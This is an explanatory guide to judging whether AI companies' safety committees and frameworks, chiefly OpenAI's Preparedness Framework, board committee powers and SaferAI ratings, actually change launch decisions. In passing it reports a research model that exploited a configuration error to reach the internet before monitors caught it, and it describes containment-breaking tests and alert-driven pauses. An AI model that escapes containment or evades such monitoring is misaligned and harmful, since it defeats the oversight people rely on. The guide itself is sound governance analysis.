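# How to assess whether AI companies' risk governance bodies influence product decisions

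## What risk governance bodies are and what counts as influence

A risk governance body is a committee, group or officer that an AI company or its board assigns to review the risks of the company's models and products. Some of these bodies work under a safety framework, a published set of rules that states which safeguards each level of model capability requires. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

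Risk governance bodies are meant to protect the public from risky models by influencing product decisions, which are choices to release, delay, withhold, restrict or withdraw a model or feature, or to attach safeguards to it. Oversight is substantive if it changes these decisions when the evidence of risk calls for it, and nominal if it exists in charters and meetings but doesn't change decisions. The two can look the same from outside, and *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks at all.

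### Five kinds of body

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a management-level Safety Advisory Group that recommends safeguards for new models. The group is made up of leaders from across the company. Executives can accept or reject its advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decisions, according to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

A company can also give the responsibility to a single officer. OpenAI's head of Safety Systems is one of several executives who may propose changes to the company's governance rules, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. The power to propose rule changes is modest compared with the power to approve or block a launch.

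Product review offices are lower in the company hierarchy. Their staff examine products before release and negotiate with the teams that build them. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people in the United States who did this kind of AI ethics work at technology companies. One interviewee, an applied scientist, was on a team that assessed a generative AI product before release and asked the product team to block some sensitive inputs and outputs.

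Outside advisory councils bring in people the company does not employ. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* that OpenAI announced one in December 2025, a Frontier Risk Council of experienced security practitioners.

### From training to public release

A new model usually passes from the researchers who train it to the company's staff, then to customers and the public. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* describes the checks at each stage. During research, OpenAI trains its models without live internet access and has teams of models try to break out of their containment. Before employees get a model, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether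 monitors can catch unsafe actions. Employees then use it with access to the internet and company systems. Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and reviews the alerts from staff use, and outsiders test the model.

A body can therefore act well before launch. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "Critical" capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger requirements) needs safeguards while it is still in development, regardless of release plans. OpenAI went further in September 2026, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). A body can also act after launch, when monitoring or an incident gives it reason to seek new limits or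 a withdrawal.

Early action is hard to see from outside. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to reach the internet. EconoTimes reports the trigger but not who ordered the pause, which may have been a risk governance body or an engineer able to halt the work. Customers would have noticed, at most, a delay to a later model. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* warned of an earlier pause that stopping frontier training means longer waits for new products. A decision about training can therefore effectively be a product decision.

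### Influence is a difference

Influence here means the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the governance body. Suppose a safety committee recommends a three-week delay and the company launches three weeks late. If the servers needed those three weeks anyway, the committee did not influence the launch date, even though the company appears to have followed its advice. The company's actual decision is recorded somewhere, but an assessor has to infer what it would have decided without the committee.

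"Without the body" could mean that the committee exists but stays quiet about this launch, or that the company never set up the committee. If a product team drops a feature in March because it expects the committee to object in June, only the second reading counts that as influence. The second reading is better because it includes effects that begin before any meeting.

Influence is also separate from formal authority, which is the written right to approve, delay or stop a product decision. A group with no veto has influence if executives follow its advice, while a committee that approves every proposal has none, even if it holds a veto. Influence can also be harmful. A committee's sign-off could reassure executives about a launch they would otherwise have delayed, which would be a real effect but the opposite of substantive oversight.

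A governance body's influence is hard to isolate because other pressures can favor the same product change. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff got their way most often when they presented a problem as a matter of regulation, product quality or a public relations crisis, and that regulation worked best. One interviewee said that a lawyer who calls something a legal requirement "will override any amount of executive disgruntlement". So when a product changes after an ethics review, the company may have changed it mainly to comply with the law. The reviewers still contributed if they found the problem and took it to the lawyer. To judge how much, an assessor needs to establish whether anyone else would have done so in time.

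### The forms influence takes

The table lists forms of influence from weakest to strongest, ordered roughly by how much the company gives up. The examples illustrate each form but are not meant to show who or what brought them about.

| Form | What happens to the product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Added documentation | It ships unchanged, with the risks and reasons on file | OpenAI's written justification for accepting the risk that remains in a model |
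| Added safeguards | It ships with filters, monitoring or refusals | A blocklist that one company installed before public demonstrations, in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues |
| Restricted access | It ships to fewer people, or with fewer functions | A release to vetted security professionals only |
| Delay | It ships later | OpenAI's holding back of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that needed more time to meet safety standards |
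| Withholding | It does not ship | A model whose remaining risk stays above the level the company accepts |

The order is rough. A safeguard that cripples a popular feature can hurt the business more than a two-day delay. Documentation ranks higher when work cannot continue without it, as OpenAI proposed for training runs. Even an ordinary justification can have some effect. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets frontier AI laws, commits it to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. An outsider who obtained that record could later check whether those conditions had occurred and whether anyone had acted.

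Still, weak forms of influence are weak evidence of power because they are the easiest to achieve. Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had far more control over finding and measuring problems than over fixing them. Fixing a problem often disrupts launch plans, whereas measuring it does not. One interviewee, whose team had put a fairness metric into the company's testing platform where every engineer could see it, said that "having people take action on it is another" thing. Even a safeguard that is put in place can do little for safety. The blocklist in the table broke other systems at the company, a sign that nobody had tested it properly.

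Disputes often end in the middle of the scale. When reviewers asked the product team to block sensitive inputs and outputs, the team refused because it thought the function would be exciting to sell. After some back and forth, it kept the function but accepted more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. The reviewers changed the product but did not get the block they wanted to address misuse, and a tally of accepted recommendations would hide that.

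### Why a company might build a body that changes little

The most obvious reason for a company to ignore its safety committee is money. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites the governance researcher Jonas Schuett's argument that pausing development costs so much that companies have a strong incentive to comply superficially. But this does not explain why a company would have a safety committee in the first place.

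In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written procedures) from its day-to-day work. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because society regards them as proper, rather than because they coordinate the work, as the usual theory held. They also argued that having these structures brings an organisation legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not they help with the work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate may attract grants and better students even if the appointment is a poor way to get classes taught. An AI company that appoints eminent people to an advisory council could gain in the same way without taking any of their advice.

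When following the formal structure would get in the way of the work, the organisation keeps the structure but lets the work diverge from it, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. The signs they described are vague goals, conflicts settled informally instead of by the rules, ceremonial inspections, and a lack of visible data on results. Decoupling is most likely where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Customers and governments can inspect a car much more easily than a high school graduate, for example. Safety review is also hard to judge because its output is harm that did not happen. Ahlawat and colleagues note that even when a review changes a product, nobody can easily say what harm the change averted.

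Decoupling does not require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside decoupled organisations mostly believe in what they are doing, and that the show of confidence is "in no way fraudulent". The sincerity of a committee's members is therefore poor evidence that the committee influences decisions. A better indicator comes from their prediction that such organisations will try to keep inspection and evaluation to a minimum. A company that keeps no record of what its reviews changed, and lets nobody else examine the reviews, fits this prediction.

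Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises a 1992 article by the legal scholar Lauren Edelman on how employers responded to the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. The Act banned employers from discriminating but did not clearly define discrimination, so employers worked out for themselves what compliance meant. Many adopted policies and programmes that symbolised change but did little for women and minorities at work. Edelman's *Working Law* (2016) names three conditions that favour such symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and legal intermediaries who interpret the rules. At least the first two apply to frontier AI. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to meet California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice, and under it the company itself decides, by "holistic judgment", whether a model has reached a capability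 threshold.

Edelman also argues that symbols that spread widely enough begin to persuade the people who are meant to see through them. *Working Law* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2019) summarises how judges came to infer from an employer's structures that it did not discriminate, without scrutinising whether those structures worked. An auditor who marks a requirement as met because a safety committee exists makes the same mistake.

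It is unclear how far these findings apply to AI companies, since Meyer and Rowan drew many of their examples from schools and hospitals, and Edelman studied employment. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) applies the idea to AI. It suggests, as a proposition to test, that regulatory pressure increases the number of visible governance structures without a matching gain in operational control. The interviews by Ahlawat and colleagues are closer to direct evidence. They found "significant decoupling" between ethics practices and changes in product direction, but the interviewees were ethics staff describing their own frustrations, and product managers might give a different account.

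Why a company set up a governance body is a weak guide to what the body does now, because a committee founded for publicity can later acquire staff, a routine and allies. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a commentary on Edelman's book, asks under what conditions symbolic structures might prove effective. The interviews offer a partial answer, since reviewers had a stronger bargaining position where the company had made ethics review a fixed step in its release process.

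### Three questions from US prosecutors

American prosecutors have long had to distinguish real oversight from oversight that exists only for show. When a company has broken the law, they must judge whether its compliance programme was effective at the time of the offence and whether it is effective when they decide on charges. The answer affects the penalty, as the Ethics & Compliance Initiative explains. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) tells prosecutors to ask whether the programme is well designed, whether the company is applying it earnestly and in good faith, and whether it works in practice. The Department restates the second question as whether the programme has the resources and power to function.

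A risk governance body's charter, safety framework, risk thresholds and reporting lines show how it is designed, and reading them can reveal real gaps. For example, OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation (using models to distort what people believe and do) as exploratory and has not set detailed risk tiers for it. A reviewer therefore has fewer defined criteria for judging a launch on manipulation risk than on cyberattack risk. But documents show only what a company has chosen to write down. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies on their published frameworks, warns that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal governance, and vice versa.

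Assessing resources and power requires different evidence, such as budgets, staffing, access to models and the treatment of people who object. The U.S. Department of Justice's restatement is useful because it turns a question about attitude into one about things an assessor can count. In the 2020 edition, the Department also directed prosecutors to ask whether management enforces the programme or quietly pressures staff to break the rules. A well-designed programme can still have little power. Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an applied scientist who joined the work on a major launch three months beforehand and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company would have done well on design, since it had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures.

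Only the history of particular decisions can show whether the body works in practice: what the product team planned before the review, what the reviewers asked for, and what the company shipped. Asking the reviewers is not enough, because people can work inside a review process for years without knowing whether it changes anything. Twelve of the 26 interviewees reported having little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions, or seeing ethics as one consideration among many in those decisions.

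Unlike a prosecutor, who starts from an offence and so already has a failure to explain, someone assessing an AI company mostly looks at launches after which nothing visibly went wrong. Many launches would have gone fine without any review.

### The body that never says no

Suppose two companies have each launched twenty products, and neither company's safety committee has ever blocked one. At one company the committee gets a finished plan the day before launch and signs it. At the other, product teams know what the committee will not accept, and they fix or abandon bad ideas months before anyone schedules a review. This second pattern is anticipatory compliance. It may be the most valuable influence a body can have, and it leaves no veto behind. The two committees have identical records and could hardly be more different. (How much a run of missing vetoes should shift an assessor's opinion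 is partly a matter of arithmetic, which belongs with the final weighing of evidence.)

The record could also be empty because none of the twenty products was dangerous, or because the committee had the power to stop a launch but too lenient a standard for using it.

Reviewers can also anticipate how the product team will respond and adjust their recommendations accordingly. One person Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had learned that product teams think about responsible AI at the very end of development, and so concentrated on fixes that could still be made then rather than spending much time on deeper ones, such as collecting new data. This is a sensible way to get something done, but it means that a body can see nearly all its recommendations accepted because it has stopped making the ones that would meet resistance. A high acceptance rate is therefore as ambiguous as an absence of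 vetoes, because both measure only what happened at the review, and either side may have made the decisive adjustment beforehand.

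## Reading the written rules on who can stop a launch

A committee that has never blocked a product may never have had the power to do so. Its charter can show whether it did, so an assessment starts with the written rules. They show only formal authority, but an assessor can also use them to identify whose decision to ask about at each later launch and which records should exist if the company followed its procedure.

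### Eight questions for a charter or framework

Companies' safety frameworks have a good deal in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists conditions for halting development, oversight mechanisms and procedures for updating the policy among the shared elements. The differences that matter for a launch are in the details, and eight questions bring most of them out:

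1. What triggers a review?
2. Which launches are exempt, and who decides that they are?
3. Who recommends?
4. Who decides?
5. Who can override the recommendation, and who can reverse the decision?
6. What happens if nobody gives approval?
7. Does anyone have to record the reasons?
8. Who may amend the rules?

Readers can easily overlook what a charter says will happen if the safety committee hasn't approved a launch. Suppose two charters both require the committee to review every major launch. One company holds the product until the committee signs, while the other ships on the planned date unless the committee objects. If the test results reach the committee late, the first company delays the launch and the second ships on time. Requiring a signature also gives product teams a reason to hand over their evidence early, because late evidence delays their launch.

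Exemptions can undo a strong power. A veto over "major" launches is worth little if the product team decides what counts as major.

A rule that executives "will" do something binds them more tightly than a rule that they "may" do it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most of the twelve companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions like pausing development, and that it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Another warning sign is a sentence that omits who acts, such as "the model may be approved".

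A committee's minutes show what it recommended, but if executives or the board override that recommendation, the minutes don't show why. An override leaves a usable record only if whoever made it has to write down the reason.

### How a launch moves through OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, answers most of the eight questions, some of them in an appendix on decision-making. It requires a review of any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an earlier report on safeguards already covers the risk. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that substantially extend what AI can do, even if only employees will use them. It also includes significant changes to existing products, such as letting customers retrain a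 model or publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases, so a product team cannot exempt itself, at least if the group hears about the case.

However, the framework leaves out many risks. It tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A companion feature that harmed users one at a time would not normally qualify. In the same version, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to usage policies and the Model Spec, its document on how models should behave. Someone assessing a consumer product therefore has to find out which other body, if any, reviews it.

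For a launch within scope, staff first run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper testing by experts. The two thresholds are "High", for models that significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and "Critical", for models that create a new kind of threat.

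If the model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, what would prevent it, how well those measures work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better safeguards or different launch conditions. None of these options is a flat recommendation not to launch. OpenAI also tells the group to make its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. This instruction is reasonable, but it steers the group towards added safeguards and restricted access rather than delay.

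The group's recommendation then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which Appendix B defines as the CEO or a person the CEO designates. So one person makes the go/no-go decision and can accept whatever risk remains. The CEO can also decide without the group's participation, because the group cannot, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster", so a missing recommendation does not hold up a launch. A company could reasonably want this rule, because without it a committee could block a product by never meeting. But the rule has no time limit or other condition, so the CEO does not have to wait a set period for the group's view or show that the group was stalling.

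The framework is also unclear about whether the CEO can launch a model after the Safety Advisory Group finds its safeguards insufficient. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and it makes the group responsible for determining whether they do. On one reading, launching against the group's finding breaks the framework because the condition for deployment was not met. On the other, the CEO's right to accept remaining risk makes the finding advisory, and the launch is an ordinary exercise of authority. An assessor should ask the company which reading it uses, preferably before it has a disputed launch to defend.

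The board is above the CEO. Under Appendix B, its Safety and Security Committee gets "visibility into processes" and may review decisions and demand reports, but the power to reverse a decision "where necessary" belongs to the full board. Appendix B does not require the CEO to tell the committee about a disagreement before the launch. This matters most when a release is hard to undo. If the board learns of a problem after the launch, it can withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but it can't recall weights that outsiders have downloaded.

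OpenAI commits to documenting the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. For major deployments, it also promises to publish its reasoning for deploying, with redactions where necessary, but this promise does not cover models it decides to withhold. OpenAI does not specifically promise to record a CEO's reasons for rejecting the group's advice, which an assessor of the group's influence would most want to see.

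Leadership decides on changes to the framework as it does on launches, after the group reviews the proposal and makes a recommendation. The executive whose launches the rules constrain therefore also approves the rules, subject to the board.

### The board committee's stronger powers

Someone who read only Appendix B would underestimate the Safety and Security Committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed, and that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. OpenAI also said the committee would approve an integrated framework with success criteria for launches. Appendix B, written seven months later, includes no such approval step, though it is unclear whether the Preparedness Framework is the framework OpenAI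 meant.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public mission written into its charter, controlled by the OpenAI nonprofit. California's attorney general, who supervises charitable assets in the state, could have objected. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return for no objection. The committee, which belongs to the nonprofit, can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". A contract between the nonprofit and the corporation must also give the committee "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.

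The board committee's power to halt a model below the thresholds adds to the Preparedness Framework, under which the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action once tests show that a model is below them. The committee may still stop that model, for instance because it distrusts the tests.

The memorandum is also harder to withdraw from than a framework. Neither party can terminate it without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court hears disputes. OpenAI's nonprofit must give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, was also promised advance notice of significant corporate governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

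The scope of the approval right is less certain. It could mean that no model ships until the committee has approved it, or that the committee may step in when it chooses. The contract should settle this, but OpenAI is required to give a copy only to the attorney general. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, points out that OpenAI has not explained how it interprets "safety and security" here, and asks it to disclose the wording. The campaign also quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee. He mentioned a "final review" of models, which sounds like a standing check before release. But he also said the committee had "formally requested" delays, and a request is weaker than the right to require a delay. Both phrases are weak evidence, since Kolter was describing practice rather than interpreting a contract.

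The memorandum also requires the corporation's directors and the members of the committee to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. This provision does not mention a CEO making the go/no-go decision under Appendix B, and the Preparedness Framework doesn't list what the CEO may weigh. The CEO and the committee could therefore properly reach different answers from the same evidence.

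### What the May 2026 framework adds

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet Californian and European law, covers some launches that the Preparedness Framework leaves out. Its definition of systemic risk includes a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far lower than the Preparedness Framework's, which is thousands of casualties. The Frontier Governance Framework also includes harmful manipulation among its risk categories. However, it applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released externally, and covers internal use only in some cases.

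It adds little about who decides. A model whose remaining risk is acceptable "may be approved" for development and internal use, but OpenAI doesn't say who approves it. For deployment governance, OpenAI refers the reader back to Appendix B. The company must write a justification for accepting the risk, informed by the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations "as available and appropriate". So it can write the justification without a recommendation from the group, just as it can launch a model without one under Appendix B.

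OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for compliance with the European code of practice, and its own board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI does not state whether that board could stop a launch in Europe while the American company went ahead.

The rules on amendment have a similar gap. The relevant heading refers to an "update and approval process", but nobody in that process has the stated job of approving changes. Several senior officers and the Safety Advisory Group can propose them, the legal department runs the process, and the board committee and the Irish directors receive material updates "for oversight".

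The campaign Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's newer framework a watered-down version of its Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to stop developing a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. The newer framework omits this commitment and doesn't make the Safety Advisory Group responsible for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. The campaign thinks this matters because OpenAI faces penalties under California law for breaching the newer framework.

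In announcing the document, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The two accounts are compatible, because a company can intend to keep its stricter rules and still want to avoid fines for breaking them. An assessor should note beside each rule which document it comes from and who could enforce it. For example, the power to halt a release comes from an agreement with a state attorney general, while the Safety Advisory Group's role comes mostly from a policy that OpenAI can rewrite.

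### A disputed launch under OpenAI's rules

To see how the documents fit together, suppose the Safety Advisory Group finds on Monday that a new model isn't protected well enough against misuse for cyberattacks, and the CEO wants to release it on Friday.

Under Appendix B, the CEO can accept the remaining risk and keep the date. The group's finding goes on file, and an employee who considers the launch a breach can raise a concern under a separate policy. If the board committee finds out, it can demand reports, and the full board can reverse the decision. Under the memorandum, the committee itself can halt the release. If its approval right covers individual launches, the company also needs the committee's approval to keep the Friday date. The Frontier Governance Framework adds a written justification, which would have to explain why the risk was acceptable despite the group's finding. The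 justification could omit the finding if someone judged it not "appropriate".

On paper, the CEO, the board committee and the board can stop a launch at OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group can't, so its influence depends on persuading one of them. In the example, much depends on whether the committee hears about Monday's finding before Friday, which the published rules do not guarantee.

### Checking that the text is current

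An assessor who quotes a superseded rule will lose the argument with the company quickly, so the version needs checking against later announcements. OpenAI promised to review the Preparedness Framework at least once a year, and expected to update it before any model reached the Critical threshold. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain noted that the text was 17 months old and still did not mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release. (A review that ended in no changes would technically keep the annual promise.)

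By then OpenAI had promised to "evolve" the framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported this as a rewrite. But on 1 September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical cybersecurity threshold, it still linked to the April 2025 framework as the standard. Four weeks later OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its safety documentation for training runs.

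Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appears to be the latest full text on who decides whether to launch. OpenAI's *Safety* news page shows no newer version among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026. The staged safety reviews that OpenAI described on 18 November appear to add to Version 2, but they come from a web post rather than a numbered revision.

The delay has left one rule hard to apply. At the Critical cybersecurity threshold, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 contains no such standard, and it doesn't make clear whether publishing one in a web post would be enough to lift the halt, or who would decide.

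Newer posts can also create stopping powers that the framework lacks. Under the monitoring system that OpenAI described in August, an automated alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This gives staff on duty a role, not mentioned in Appendix B, in stopping a training run or an evaluation. The role is arguably stronger than the Safety Advisory Group's, because the default in case of doubt is to stop. But a company can drop a practice described in a web post more quietly than a rule in a versioned framework.

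### Five other companies beside OpenAI

OpenAI's path from adviser to executive to board is unusually well documented. In most published frameworks, it is hard to tell who has the final say. The table compares OpenAI with five competitors on two points from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*: whether the company documents a dedicated executive risk officer, and how firmly it commits to stopping when its safeguards are inadequate. The last column gives the risk governance score, which covers decision-making, challenge, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency.

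| Company | Executive risk officer | Commitment to stop | Risk governance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None noted | Halts development at the Critical threshold; no rule on withdrawing a released model | 35% |
| Anthropic | A similar position, documented in detail | Pauses training of more capable models; withdrawal of a released model is a last resort | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | None noted | No clear, binding commitment | 12% |
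| Meta | None noted | Stops development if safeguards fail, but only where the model would "uniquely enable" a threat | 15% |
| Microsoft | A related role, without a detailed description | No clear, binding commitment | 25% |
| xAI | None noted | "May temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable" | 16% |

The conditions in the third column greatly affect what each rule requires. Meta's wording is firm about stopping, but the rule wouldn't cover a dangerous model if existing tools already made the same attack possible. xAI keeps discretion over whether a risk is unjustifiable and whether to act even if it is. Anthropic is firmer on training than on deployment, where it commits to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". That could mean stopping a launch or shipping with a temporary filter.

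Anthropic and OpenAI also both allow themselves to relax safeguards in response to competitors. Anthropic reserves the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer reaches the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, reasoning that it would then add little to the risk. OpenAI allows a similar adjustment only if it acknowledges the change publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the competitor. A competitor's release might therefore lead either company to permit a launch that its safety committee could have opposed under the earlier requirements.

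These entries describe the frameworks that the raters scored, and some have since changed. Anthropic's row is based on version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, but the company released version 3 in February 2026. The rows show where to look in each framework, but anyone assessing a launch needs the version that was in force on the launch date.

### What ratings of frameworks can and cannot add

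Ratings save an assessor time if the assessor knows what went into them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion is scored from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and discretionary language scores lower than a firm commitment. Overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%.

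These scores are low partly because they are measured against a standard the raters call aspirational. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies have already done. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% on risk governance. The median risk governance score is 20%, and no other dimension has as wide a gap. Because each of these provisions is already in use at some company, others can't easily argue that they are impractical. Even so, the median score for having an executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve companies score 0% on internal audit.

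The overall score is a poor guide to who can stop a launch, because governance makes up only a quarter of it. Google DeepMind ranks fifth overall but tenth on governance. Amazon scores 74% on measures to prevent model theft, the highest of any company, because it wrote nearly three pages about its security infrastructure. That score doesn't show whether anyone at Amazon can hold back a product.

Rankings also depend on what the rater counts. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta makes more explicit commitments. AI Lab Watch, which also considers other evidence, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which uses 33 indicators in six domains, also places Google DeepMind higher. An investor who saw only one of these ratings could think the order is more settled than it is.

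SaferAI helped G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, and G42 came second on governance with 38%. The researchers disclose this possible conflict of interest. A framework written with a rater's help will naturally contain what the rater looks for, so the score need not reflect leniency, but it is weaker evidence of G42's practice.

A more serious problem is that a company can earn a high mark for a written commitment alone. Naver, a South Korean company with an overall score of 10%, received 90% on how often it evaluates its models, because its framework specifies an evaluation every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. On the raters' scale, 90% means that "implementation appears complete, robust, and mature", but they based the score on the stated schedule and did not check whether Naver had kept to it. Checking matters because companies may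 not follow their frameworks. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

Scoring only the frameworks can also miss real authority. The strongest formal power over launches at OpenAI is the board committee's right to halt a release even when the thresholds would allow it. That right is in the memorandum with the attorney general but not in the Preparedness Framework, so a rater who follows the method correctly has to ignore it.

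An earlier version of the researchers' ratings covered everything a company had published, including research papers and system cards (the reports that developers publish with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards). They dropped this approach because such publications may record something a company did only once, whereas a framework is a formal commitment to keep doing it. Companies also differ greatly in how much they publish, so a broad search favours the largest. The researchers still defend scoring documents, arguing that companies ought to disclose the practices on their list and that any liability created by a detailed commitment is the accountability a framework is supposed to provide.

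This is a good argument for treating a low score as a finding. A company that will not write down who can stop a launch has kept its options open, whatever its staff do in practice. It is a much weaker argument for trusting a high score, and the researchers acknowledge that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

The most useful part of the assessment for an outsider is therefore the written reasoning behind its 780 individual scores. For each company and criterion, the researchers quote the relevant passage, explain why it does or does not meet the standard, and suggest an improvement. An assessor can check the governance passages against the current version, then request a particular record for each promise, such as the Capabilities Report for a named model or the minutes of the meeting that discussed it.

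## Checking independence, information and resources

OpenAI's board committee can halt a release, but that right is of little use if the members learn about a problem after the launch, can't interpret the test results, or owe their seats to the executive who wants to ship. An assessor can rarely find these weaknesses in a charter, and so has to ask who the members are, what they are told and when, and who works for them.

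### Effective challenge, the bank regulators' standard

Banks have a similar problem with the statistical models they use to price loans and predict losses. The people who check a model often work for the same bank as the people who profit from it. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, called for banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can both find a model's limitations and "produce appropriate changes".

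Effective challenge requires reviewers who are competent to understand the model, have incentives that don't reward them for approving it, and have enough influence to get it changed. SR 11-7 generally calls for validators who had no part in developing or using the model and have no stake in whether it passes.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps effective challenge but describes its conditions as expertise, "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and the standing and influence to effect change. Incentives are no longer a separate condition, although the text still mentions misaligned incentives as a conflict of interest. The older wording suits AI companies better, because a reviewer can be independent on the organisation chart and still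 hold shares that rise in value after a successful launch.

The new guidance is also weaker. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices or breaches of law. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". An assessor can therefore use effective challenge as a test but can't present it as a rule that an AI company has broken.

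### Five weaknesses and how to check for them

Members are in a weak position if the executives they oversee can appoint or remove them. An assessor should ask who fills each seat, who can remove a member and on what grounds, and how long terms last. Employees who sit on a committee also have ordinary jobs, so the assessor should ask who decides their promotions. Comparing the dates when members left over the past three years with the dates of disputed launches can show whether members who object tend to lose their seats, though a single match could easily be a coincidence.

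Financial interest is harder to assess because most employees of an AI start-up own shares in it, so asking who holds shares reveals little. More useful questions are whether anyone's bonus depends on a launch date, how large each member's holding is compared with their other wealth, and whether any voting member has no stake. Outside members should disclose consulting contracts and investments, including investments in competitors, which could bias them towards delaying launches. The minutes should show when members left the room because of a conflict of interest.

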